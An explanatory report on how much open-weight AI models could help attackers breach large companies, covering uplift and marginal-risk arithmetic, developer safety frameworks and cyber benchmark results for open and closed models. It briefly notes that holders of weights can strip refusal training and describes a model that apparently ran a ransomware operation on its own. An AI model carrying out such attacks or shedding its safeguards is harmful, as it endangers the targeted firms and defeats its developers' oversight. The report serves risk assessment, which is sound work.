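# Could an open-weight AI model meaningfully help a cyberattack on a major company?

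## What the question asks

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Companies in China, the United States and elsewhere publish such models, and people use them to write software, answer customers' questions and search through documents. The same models can help someone break into a computer network. It is hard to say how much they help, especially when the target is a large company that defends itself and the attacker has other tools.

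The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than a hundred experts, found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored hackers use AI in their operations. It left open whether AI had made attacks more numerous or more damaging overall, partly because better detection also raises the number of recorded attacks. A list of attacks in which somebody used a model is therefore weak evidence that models meaningfully help, since some of those attacks might have succeeded without one.

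### Weights, and who holds them

A language model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model produces useful output, and afterwards they contain what it has learned. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the file of weights costs almost nothing. Anyone with the file and a computer with enough memory to load it can run the model.

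With a closed model, the developer keeps that file on servers it controls. Users send requests through an app or their own software and receive only the answers. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models mostly work this way. Some forms of access fall between closed and open, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) draws the important line at whether the public can download the weights. If the public can't, the developer can still tighten its filters, cut off a user or shut the model down.

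"Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight". It normally means that the developer has also published the training code and data, which most developers of downloadable models don't do. This difference matters to scientists who want to reproduce a model, but an attacker needs only the weights. Licence terms don't offer much protection either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it.

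A developer that releases a model's weights loses most of its safeguards against misuse. Monitoring, filters and account bans work only while the developer controls access. The main safeguard within the model itself is training to refuse harmful requests, and a person who has the weights can often undo that training. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models, tried two leading Chinese open-weight models on hacking tasks and reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that safeguards barely interfered. Release is also permanent, because removing the file from a website doesn't delete the copies people have already made.

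A local model is an open-weight model that runs on hardware the user controls, from a laptop to a private server. It needs no account, and no outside company sees what the user asks. This privacy appeals to firms with confidential data, and it might also appeal to attackers.

### "Local or foreign"

People who worry about attackers with "a local or foreign model" may have any of three quite different arrangements in mind.

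The cheapest setup is a small model on a personal computer. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models in mid-2025 were about 400 times larger than others. An ordinary computer can hold only the small ones. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) write in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that small models were until recently too weak to run a break-in by themselves, but also cite newer research in which they perform competitively.

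Larger open-weight models need rented or private servers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, has about 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), far more than any home computer can hold. Someone has to pay for the machines and keep the software running, but the user gets something close to a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its date) without the developer monitoring its use.

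A user can also reach a model through a foreign company's hosted service. The user opens an account and sends text to the company's servers, where the company can see it. Whether the weights are also public makes no difference to this user. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service on 23 October 2026 and released the weights on 4 November. For those twelve days it was, in practice, a closed model from a Chinese company. Moonshot had every control that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists for the operator of a hosted model: it could monitor users, slow them down, revoke their access or patch the model. How strictly a foreign operator uses those controls against hackers is a separate question. A VPN, which makes a user's traffic appear to come from another place, can matter only for this kind of access, since a model on the user's own machine runs regardless of location.

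The word "foreign" is also ambiguous, because it can describe where a model comes from or where it runs. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warned that users can download a Chinese model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The report was written to argue against American dependence on Chinese technology, but its technical observation is right. If a copy of a Chinese model runs on a server in Ohio, whoever runs that server controls the copy.

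Most of the best-known open-weight families of late 2026 do come from China:

| Family | Developer | Country |
|---|---|---|
| GLM | Zhipu | China |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | China |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | China |
| Qwen | Alibaba | China |
| Ergo | Amazon | United States |

Amazon (2026) released Ergo on 1 December, and customers can download it or use it through Amazon's cloud. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models and Ergo first among American ones. He places both some months behind the best closed models on a general index of ability.

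### Uplift, and compared with what

Uplift is how much a model increases an attacker's success, speed or scale over a baseline. The baseline is the best the attacker could do without that model, including by using other models. Most disagreements about whether open-weight models are dangerous involve the definition of the baseline more than the definition of uplift.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) expresses one kind of uplift as a ratio:

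$$\text{efficacy uplift} = \frac{\text{expected probability of success with AI}}{\text{expected probability of success at baseline}}$$

In an invented example, a criminal group without AI breaks into 20 of every 1,000 companies it tries, and with a new open-weight model it breaks into 30. The uplift is 1.5, meaning the group breaks into 1.5 times as many companies, and 970 of the 1,000 attempts still fail. Both "a 50% increase" and "a rise of one percentage point" describe this result accurately.

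Now suppose the same group could have managed 28 with an older open-weight model it already had. Compared with that, the new model's uplift is only about 1.07. Both calculations are correct, but they use different baselines. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a baseline of attackers who make little or no use of AI, which suits measuring what AI as a whole has changed. The baseline for judging one particular model has to include search engines, ready-made hacking software, models the attacker has already downloaded, and whatever the attacker can get out of closed models. One AI developer's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), uses this stricter standard, referring to "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools.

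But the stricter baseline can miss a large rise in risk spread over several releases, because it compares each new model only with the last one. If five releases each raise an attacker's success rate by a fifth, the rate ends up about 2.5 times as high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same warning about "marginal risk", the policy term for the risk a release adds to what already exists. So it makes sense to ask for both the gain over no AI and the gain over the next-best model, though often these numbers don't exist. Zhang notes that researchers struggle to establish a shared baseline at all.

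How much a model helps depends as much on who the attacker is as on what they could use instead. Zhang proposes describing attackers by technical skill, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time, and criticises safety tests for routinely leaving these assumptions unstated. A state agency with its own specialists may gain little except speed from a model that its staff can outperform. A beginner may gain a great deal and still be very unlikely to succeed. Going from one success in 10,000 attempts to one in 1,000 is a tenfold uplift, but a well-run bank could reasonably be unconcerned about any one such beginner, though it might worry about 5,000 of them.

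A model could meaningfully help attackers in four ways. It could raise the chance that an attack on a given company succeeds. It could lower the skill an attacker needs, so that more people can try. It could let the same people go after more targets at once. Or it could make each attempt cheaper, in wages or in computing. At launch, for example, Moonshot charged half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). For a major company, the first is the most direct threat and the hardest to demonstrate. The other three lead to more attempts, which hurt the company only if some of the additional ones succeed. They could still do plenty of damage across the economy, even if no well-defended firm noticed a difference.

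### What an intruder has to do

Breaking into a company takes several stages, and a model may help with one and be useless at the next.

The attacker first has to get in, perhaps with a stolen password, a deceptive email or a flaw in an internet-facing system. The first machine rarely holds anything valuable, so the attacker then has to spread to other accounts and machines. Eventually the attacker reaches something valuable, such as customer records, the payment system, or enough control to lock the company's files and demand a ransom. The attacker has to avoid detection throughout, because an intruder who is spotted early may leave with nothing.

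AI systems are better at some parts of this path than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged them particularly good at finding software flaws and writing malicious code. It judged them poor at long sequences of steps, where they lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from simple mistakes. It also said there were no known real attacks that AI had carried out from start to finish. But Happe and colleagues describe a ransomware operation, documented in July 2026, that a language model performed entirely by itself. This case shows that a model can complete every stage of an attack against some target, but whether one could do so against a major company depends on how well the company is defended.

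### Why a major company is different

When a small firm has a neglected server on the internet and nobody watching it, getting in is most of what an attacker has to do. An intruder can spend days trying things that fail, without consequence, because nobody will notice.

A major company also has defences against intruders who have already broken in. It typically divides its network into zones, so that one compromised machine does not open the rest, and requires a second proof of identity for access to sensitive systems. Software on each machine reports odd behaviour, and staff read those reports and can disconnect a machine or cancel an account. Inside a monitored network, an intruder has to avoid setting off an alarm at every step, while the defenders need to notice only once. Noisy trial and error, which takes an AI system so little effort, is therefore risky there. Zhang repeats a common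 saying in the field, that attackers need just one successful exploit (working code that takes advantage of a software flaw) while defenders must guard against everything, but this fairly describes only the initial break-in.

AISI says that the simulated networks in its tests lack the active defenders and defensive tools of a well-defended organisation, and that a model isn't penalised for setting off alerts. A good result is therefore stronger evidence that a model could attack a neglected server than that it could attack a well-defended bank.

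But a large company also has more employees to deceive, more software to keep up to date, and more worth stealing. The British government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26* found that 69% of large businesses had experienced a breach or attack in the previous twelve months, against 46% of small ones and 42% of the very smallest. Those figures include failed attacks as well as successful ones, and firms with monitoring staff notice more of both. The survey also defines a large business as one with 250 or more employees, which includes many firms that are not major companies.

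Larger businesses also tend to be better prepared, though many still have gaps. Cyber Exchange's *Government publishes annual cyber security breaches survey* reported that 75% of large businesses and 53% of medium ones had an incident response plan in the previous year's survey. In the 2025/26 edition, the figure across businesses of all sizes was 25%, according to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog. The same edition found that 48% of large businesses had reviewed their immediate suppliers. An attacker who cannot get past a company's own defences may have more success through a supplier that can log in to the company's systems but has no one monitoring security at night.

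## Risk models: when a more capable model makes an attack more likely to succeed

An AI model that makes one stage of a break-in easier may greatly raise the attacker's overall chance of success or barely change it, depending on how hard the other stages are. Researchers who build risk models estimate how an AI model changes the attacker's chance of completing each stage, then combine these estimates into an overall chance of success.

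### Marginal risk

The quantity they usually want is marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what attackers could already do. For a single attack it is a subtraction:

$$\text{marginal risk} = P(\text{success with the model}) - P(\text{success with the best alternative})$$

An uplift ratio divides the same two chances, so it doesn't show how large the risk was to begin with. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends subtracting them instead for this reason. It points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

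In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out the version of this idea usually used in the debate over open-weight models. They asked anyone claiming a danger to name the attacker and the method, describe the existing risk and defences, show how much risk open models add, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state the assumptions. Six of the seven published misuse studies they checked did not fully cover this list. They then assessed one cyber case themselves, the automated search for software flaws, and judged the marginal risk low because attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the new ones too, and the team knew of no case in which a malicious user had succeeded with an open model.

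That verdict is outdated. It was made in February 2024, when Llama 2 was a typical open-weight model, and it assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. By May 2026, Anthropic had reported finding thousands of candidate flaws with a single restricted model, Mythos Preview (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, 2026). The method has held up better, but it hasn't produced an agreed answer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the added risk of open-weight over closed models as unclear.

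### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A criminal group attacking a company has to get in, spread to other machines, reach something valuable, and complete the attack before the defenders stop it. Without AI, its chances at these stages are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1. Multiplying them gives 0.003, or three successes in 1,000 attempts.

| Case | Get in | Spread | Reach | Finish | Total |
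|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| Model doubles getting in and spreading | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.012 |
| Model doubles finishing only | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.006 |
| Model makes everything but finishing certain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A model that doubles the chances of getting in and of spreading quadruples the chance of success, to 0.012. But improvements in getting in, spreading or reaching can't raise the chance of success above 0.1, because the defenders still have a 0.9 chance of stopping the group before it finishes.

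Compared with no AI, the new model adds 0.009. If the group has already downloaded an older model that would have given it a total of 0.009, the new model adds only 0.003.

Real risk models have the same basic structure, with more parts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* bases the chances without AI on historical frequencies and incident reports, which experts then review. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* links an AI model's benchmark scores to the chance of success at each stage of an attack, the number of attackers, and the damage from each successful attack, then calculates an expected annual loss. The arithmetic in such risk models is easy to check, but the step from a benchmark score to a real attacker's chance of success is much less certain. Unless a trial with people has measured it, someone has to estimate it using their judgment.

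### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives the exact chance of a successful attack if each one is the chance of passing that stage given that the attacker has passed all the earlier ones. In practice, researchers often estimate each stage separately and assume that the stages are independent. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges that its network can't calculate how success at one stage changes the chance of success at another, but maintains that the network still captures the overall chance of a successful attack. That is only true if the separate estimates already account for success at the earlier stages, and there are at least two reasons to doubt that they do.

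One problem is that multiplying the averages ignores differences between companies. Suppose the group in the example has no chance at any stage against the more careful half of companies, and double the average chance at every stage against the other half. The averages are still 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1. But the group's chance of success against the careless half is 0.4 × 0.6 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.048, or 0.024 across all companies, which is eight times the result of multiplying the averages. Weak passwords, old software and unread alarms tend to occur at the same companies, so an estimate that ignores this will be too low for the economy as a whole and too high for a well-run company.

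The other reason lowers the estimate. A model that doubles both the chance of getting in and the chance of spreading by trying far more things also sets off more alarms. If the alarms cut the chance of finishing from 0.1 to 0.025, the total falls back to 0.003, the same as without the model.

Attackers can also get in by several routes, which a single number for "getting in" doesn't distinguish. Pesoli and colleagues cite two sets of figures on how intruders first entered. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches attributes 20% to software flaws, 22% to misused credentials such as passwords, and 16% to phishing (deceptive messages). Mandiant, a security firm that investigates break-ins, attributes 33% of the cases where it could identify the route to software flaws. If a model doubled the number of successful entries through software flaws and changed nothing else, total successful entries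 would rise by roughly a fifth on Verizon's figures and a third on Mandiant's. Pesoli and colleagues conclude that cheaper flaw-finding doesn't directly make attackers more capable, because attackers can already choose the cheapest route.

A figure like 0.012 is a poor forecast when the errors are this large in both directions. The calculation is more useful for finding which stage the answer depends on.

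### What intelligence helps with

A more capable model can improve the odds least at the stages that are already easiest. It can at most double the chance of success at a stage where that chance is 0.5, but it could raise a chance of 0.1 tenfold. In the example, a more capable model could help the group most by helping it finish before the defenders react. Whether it can do that depends on why that stage is hard.

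If the obstacle is skill, a better model should help. Writing working code for an unfamiliar system takes knowledge and reasoning, which developers try to improve with each new model. But finding a flaw is only part of the work. In 2024 a broker reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits that used flaws unknown to Apple. Pesoli and colleagues stress that this is the price of an exclusive attack that works reliably, which is worth far more than a list of suspected bugs.

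A more capable model helps less with other obstacles. A company may require a second proof of identity that only an employee's phone can produce, and a model can't produce it by reasoning. A more persuasive message might get the employee to hand it over, but the attack then also depends on the employee's judgement. Avoiding detection is partly a skill, so a more capable model may be harder to detect, but it has no information about an alarm the company has kept secret. Some intrusions also require weeks of waiting. Automation makes this possible at almost no cost, and a small, cheap model may provide as much of that benefit as a large one.

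The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, recommends testing for obstacles in a similar way in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Its "bottleneck assessments" check whether a model removes a particular obstacle significantly better than other available resources do. The suggested tasks are planning an attack, finding an unknown flaw, writing complex malicious software, gaining wider access inside a system, and attacking a hardened target without human help. A model can do well on the first four in a laboratory with no defender present, so the last is the most informative for a major company.

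### Whose chances?

The chance of success at each stage depends on the attacker, so considering a different attacker can reverse the conclusion. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a group of experts has a 0.8 chance of success at each of the first three stages (getting in, spreading and reaching their goal) but the same 0.1 chance at the last. Their overall chance of success is 0.051. A model that raises their chances of getting in and spreading to 0.9 increases the total to 0.065. This is an uplift of only 1.27, compared with 4 for the ordinary criminals, but it adds 0.014 to the chance of success, compared with 0.009 for the criminals. A company targeted by such experts should therefore worry more about the model's help to them, even though the ratio is smaller.

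The Frontier Model Forum found that the thresholds in its members' safety policies focus on low-skilled attackers and generally don't address highly skilled, well-funded groups, although it accepts that these groups could do the most harm. It also left open how to compare giving a little help to many beginners with giving a lot of help to one attacker.

Zhang calls the method of describing attackers by their attributes threat-actor profiling. Established ways of mapping attacks list the steps that defenders have seen real intruders take, so they describe past behaviour well. Zhang wants evaluators to fix the profile before testing begins, much as medical researchers register a trial's design before they see the results. A tester who assumes a beginner with a weekend to spare then can't quietly present the result as reassurance about a funded team with a year. Zhang considers this most urgent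 for open-weight models, because the developer can't withdraw a released model if its evaluation turns out to have been based on the wrong attacker. A profile doesn't supply the missing probabilities, but it makes clear which attacker they apply to.

### One company or a thousand

An opportunistic attacker tries many companies and takes whatever opens. A targeted attacker has chosen one and wants that one.

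If the group in the example tries 1,000 companies, it can expect 3 breaches without the model and 12 with it. Nine more breached companies would matter a great deal to a police force or an insurer. For a single company that the group has singled out, the model raises the chance of a successful attack from 0.3% to 1.2%, so 98.8% of attempts still fail. Most of the nine additional victims will probably be companies with neglected defences, though one of them may supply a better-defended company.

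A targeted attacker can try again, but the attempts aren't independent, because the security team that stopped one is still there for the next and now knows that someone is interested. If they were independent, 50 attempts would have about a 14% chance of at least one success without the model and 45% with it. Whether trying again helps also depends on what the 0.1 means. It could mean that every company catches nine intruders in ten, or that nine companies in ten catch every intruder, in which case trying again at one of those nine achieves nothing.

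Lower costs can lead to more breaches even if attackers' ability stays the same. Suppose each attempt takes $1,000 of a skilled person's time and has a 0.3% chance of success. Each breach then costs the attackers about $333,000 on average. If a model does the same work as well for $50, that falls to about $17,000, and some attacks that used to lose money become profitable. This is the strongest argument for taking cheap open-weight models seriously even if they are less capable than the leading closed ones.

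A low price for the model only helps that much if the model does most of the work. Pesoli and colleagues give a formula for the cost of a confirmed software flaw:

$$\text{cost per confirmed flaw} = \frac{\text{cost of generating reports} + \text{cost of checking them}}{\text{number of reports} \times \text{share that are genuine}}$$

Attackers, like defenders, have to sort real flaws from false ones. Suppose an AI model produces 1,000 reports of possible flaws at $2 each, a person spends $100 checking each one, and 5% are genuine. Each confirmed flaw then costs $2,040. Halving the model's price would lower that to $2,020, while doubling the share of genuine reports would lower it to $1,020. For this work, an attacker would therefore save more with a more accurate model than with a cheaper one.

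### Existing models as the baseline

Developers use the same comparison when they decide what to release. Most leading companies have published a safety framework, a policy stating which abilities would trigger stronger safeguards. In a separate report on risk thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum explains that these frameworks suit dangers where a new model offers more than existing tools do.

The thresholds describe abilities and rarely mention probabilities. Meta's comes closest to the case of a major company, because it covers an automated break-in, from start to finish, of a corporate-scale network protected according to best practice. OpenAI's refers to "reasonably hardened targets". Amazon's covers a model that would help a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. The Forum concedes that its members have no agreed meaning for "significant" uplift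 and little agreement on what counts as best practice. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) contrast this with American aviation, where the limit for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight-hour. They argue that a limit on ability leaves out much of what determines the harm, including who the attackers are.

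The baseline for judging a model's added risk can include other companies' models. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks took competitors' models into account as of October 2025. Microsoft's policy explicitly named "currently available open-weights models". Meta's most serious threshold applied only if the harm would not happen without the particular model being assessed. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, took competitors into account only in an extreme emergency, but a revision the following year let the company consider lowering its safeguards if another developer passed one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. OpenAI adopted a similar provision in April 2025 and promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the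 other developer.

A strong open-weight model fits these provisions unusually well because it is capable and its users can remove most of its safeguards. Releasing one may therefore weaken the case for strict safeguards on closed models too.

Open-weight developers can also compare a new model with earlier open-weight models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the cyber risk of Beam, the American developer's first open-weight model, as "Limited". Under the company's framework, this means that Beam does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders, and does not materially expand threats relative to comparable open-weight models. In the company's tests, Beam did better than other Western open models and worse than the best open models overall, so the rating follows from that definition. But the comparison is little evidence of how dangerous the whole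 group is, because the result would have been the same if Beam and the comparable models had all been twice as good at hacking.

### The rising baseline

The main objection to marginal risk is that small increases add up. Suppose a safety policy blocks any release that adds more than 0.005 to an attacker's chance of success. Four models come out one after another and raise the chance from 0.003 to 0.005, 0.007, 0.009 and finally 0.012. None adds more than 0.003, so the policy allows all four, and the group that expected 3 breaches from 1,000 attempts now expects 12.

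*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to developers using a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available, instead of a "pre-AI" baseline fixed at a date such as 2023. The paper's review found that developers' policies were inconsistent about which baseline they meant.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the objection specifically about open weights. If a closed model proves dangerous, the company can withdraw it and the baseline drops again, but an open-weight model stays in the baseline permanently. The paper therefore rejects any policy of deciding whether to release an open-weight model by comparing it with the developer's previous one.

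Competition could make the rise faster. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes companies that each behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to. Williams and colleagues add that safeguards might erode suddenly if one developer's lax release gives several others grounds to lower theirs at once. They also doubt that a company can judge a competitor's model well enough to apply a rule that permits this, since assessing its own is already hard.

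Defenders of marginal risk reply that it is still the right measure of what one decision changes. If attackers can already download an equally good model, withholding another won't stop them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) takes this view and would reserve the most demanding checks for open-weight releases that exceed the best closed models. Williams and colleagues accept that comparing risk with some baseline is generally sensible, and that marginal risk is easier to measure than total risk. They object to using competitors as the baseline.

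Critics answer that every developer can make this argument at once. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* objects that the concept has become an accepted excuse for taking unacceptable risks. One commenter replied that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal share should still be a sizeable part of the total. In the counterexample that followed, three developers are each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. On those figures, the chance of at least one disaster is 99.2% with all three developers and 96% with two, so each can truthfully claim to add only 3.2 percentage points. The case is extreme, but it shows that a small marginal risk is compatible with a very high total risk.

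A developer can underestimate the risk its model adds by comparing it only with another model. Suppose one open-weight model doubles the example group's chance of getting in, and a second doubles its chance of spreading. Either model alone raises the group's overall chance of success to 0.006, so if the second developer compares its model with the first, it finds no added risk. But the group can use both models and reach 0.012, so the second release added 0.006. The correct comparison is between everything the attacker has before the release and everything the attacker has after it.

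The comparison can also go out of date. Suppose the alternative that gave the group 0.009 was a closed model, and its developer later bans the group's accounts. If the group has no other alternative, it falls back to 0.003, and an open-weight model that added 0.003 on release day now adds 0.009. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* accepts that a comparison made at release doesn't settle how much harm can follow. Developers who include closed models in the baseline should therefore ask how long attackers can keep using them.

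A more hopeful reply is that defences can improve too, which is why Kapoor and colleagues included the ease of new defences in their framework. If companies use better tools, or the extra time from a delayed release, to cut the group's chance of finishing from 0.1 to 0.025, they cancel the whole fourfold gain. But this reply needs evidence that such improvements are happening at the kind of company under attack, because a bank's better defences don't protect a supplier that has neglected its own.

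European transport regulation has long required a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. This relative standard works tolerably for trains because they tend to become safer. Models that can help an attacker tend to become more dangerous, so the same rule permits more harm each year. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers say which baseline they use and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Developers of closed models could do that by tightening access. Once the weights are public, the remaining options are better defence and restraint over the next release.

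## Benchmarks of open and closed models

Risk modelers need to estimate how much more a new AI model can do than the ones attackers already have. Most of the public evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that testers give to several models under similar conditions. Testers often summarize the results as a capability lag, which is the number of months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well.

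### Computing a lag

Zhipu, the Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. A tester can measure how far it lags behind closed models by running it and a series of them on the same tasks, finding the closed model that did about as well, and counting the time between the two release dates. On AISI's hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, which gives a lag of a little over four months.

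Matching an open-weight model to a closed model with the same score is inexact, because closed models come out at irregular intervals and the open-weight model's score usually falls between two of them. On a general index of ability kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored about 152. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150, and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored about 153, so the lag was between five and eight months. The margin of error for Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148 to 159, which is wide enough to include the score of GPT-5.5, a closed model released three days later. An average over several models is more reliable than any single match.

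### Seventy short tasks

For its July 2026 study, AISI used 70 separate tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw, taking apart a compiled program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen of them suit a technically trained person with little security experience, such as a data analyst. Another 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 call for three to ten years, and eight call for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.)

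GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025.

The match between GLM-5.2 and the two closed models held at all four skill levels, so the average did not hide a collapse on the hardest tasks. But the expert level had only eight tasks, each worth 12.5 percentage points, so the study could easily miss a moderate difference in the skills that matter most against a well-defended company. When AISI repeated the comparison with all 96 of its tasks and 20 times as many tokens, each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones. GLM-5.2 lagged further behind, by nearly seven months, on AISI's simulated company networks, where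 a model has to complete many steps in sequence.

*Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, supports the same conclusion. Irregular ran the model on its own servers and tested it on short technical tasks, multi-stage attack scenarios and open-ended searches for flaws in real software. GLM-5.2 did best on the short tasks.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. AISI compared costs on the tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

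| Open-weight model | Cost per task | Closed model it matched | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

For the price of one task with Opus 4.5, an attacker could pay for about 45 with V4-Pro. Repeated attempts help only if the model has some chance of solving the task. If that chance is 10%, 45 independent attempts will almost certainly produce a success. Saving nine dollars per task makes little difference to a group that pays people to plan its attacks, though it would matter to one that runs thousands of automated attempts. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices, so an attacker who rents servers to run the model privately could pay more or less.

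### Exploit-building and the Mythos jump

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, using different tasks and a different calculation. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for marking exams. It gives every model an ability, θ, and every task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that

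$$P(\text{model } i \text{ solves task } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

A model therefore has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI chooses the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales them so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in the odds of success. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points weaker has odds of one to ten, or a 9% chance.

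This method makes it possible to combine several benchmarks, but it reduces each model to a single number. A model that is good at puzzles and bad at writing exploits can end up level with one that has the opposite strengths. The separate benchmark scores, in per cent, tell more:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
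| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

CTF-Archive is a set of difficult "capture the flag" challenges, security puzzles in which the solver must break into a program or file to find a hidden piece of text. If all the puzzles were equally hard, GPT-5.5's odds of solving one would be about 3.7 times GLM-5.2's, a lead of about 230 points on CAISI's scale.

ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, is closer to a real attacker's work. It uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of the software and the official fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the share of milestones it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code on the victim's machine. The test doesn't measure whether a model can find unknown flaws, because the model is told where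 to look.

A four-month lag is consistent with a score of 21.4 against 57.2. The lag is measured from the release of the closed model that an open-weight model has caught up with, so it doesn't include how far the leading models have improved since. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and in April Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April jump as quickly.

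Moonshot released Kimi K3, the next major open-weight model, on its own service on 16 July, and UK AISI and CAISI tested it together before the weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench. That is well below the 76.2% average for the best American models reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

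The milestones show a starker difference than those averages. The last milestone, running any code on the victim's machine, lets an attacker take the machine over. Kimi K3 reached it on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models reached it on 20 on average. Kimi K3 would have given someone seeking a browser exploit a lot of partial work but no working exploit. Still, if the flaws were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

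The two institutes also scored GLM-5.2 at 24%, although CAISI alone had reported 21.4% two weeks earlier. Differences of two or three points between models on this benchmark therefore mean little, especially if different teams ran the tests. Kimi K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 is more convincing, and the gap of more than 40 points between Kimi K3 and the leaders is clearly real.

### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

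Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks of safety work. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives its scores on two benchmarks. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws in software, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, just ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 (83.8%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%). On ExploitBench, it scored 54.4%, well behind Mythos 5 (78.0%).

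Three models scored within a percentage point of each other on CyberGym, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) based its headline on these results. The scores may be this close because the models have reached the limits of the test, with only very hard or faulty tasks left to separate them. On ExploitBench, which still has room for higher scores, the gap between open and closed models was 24 points.

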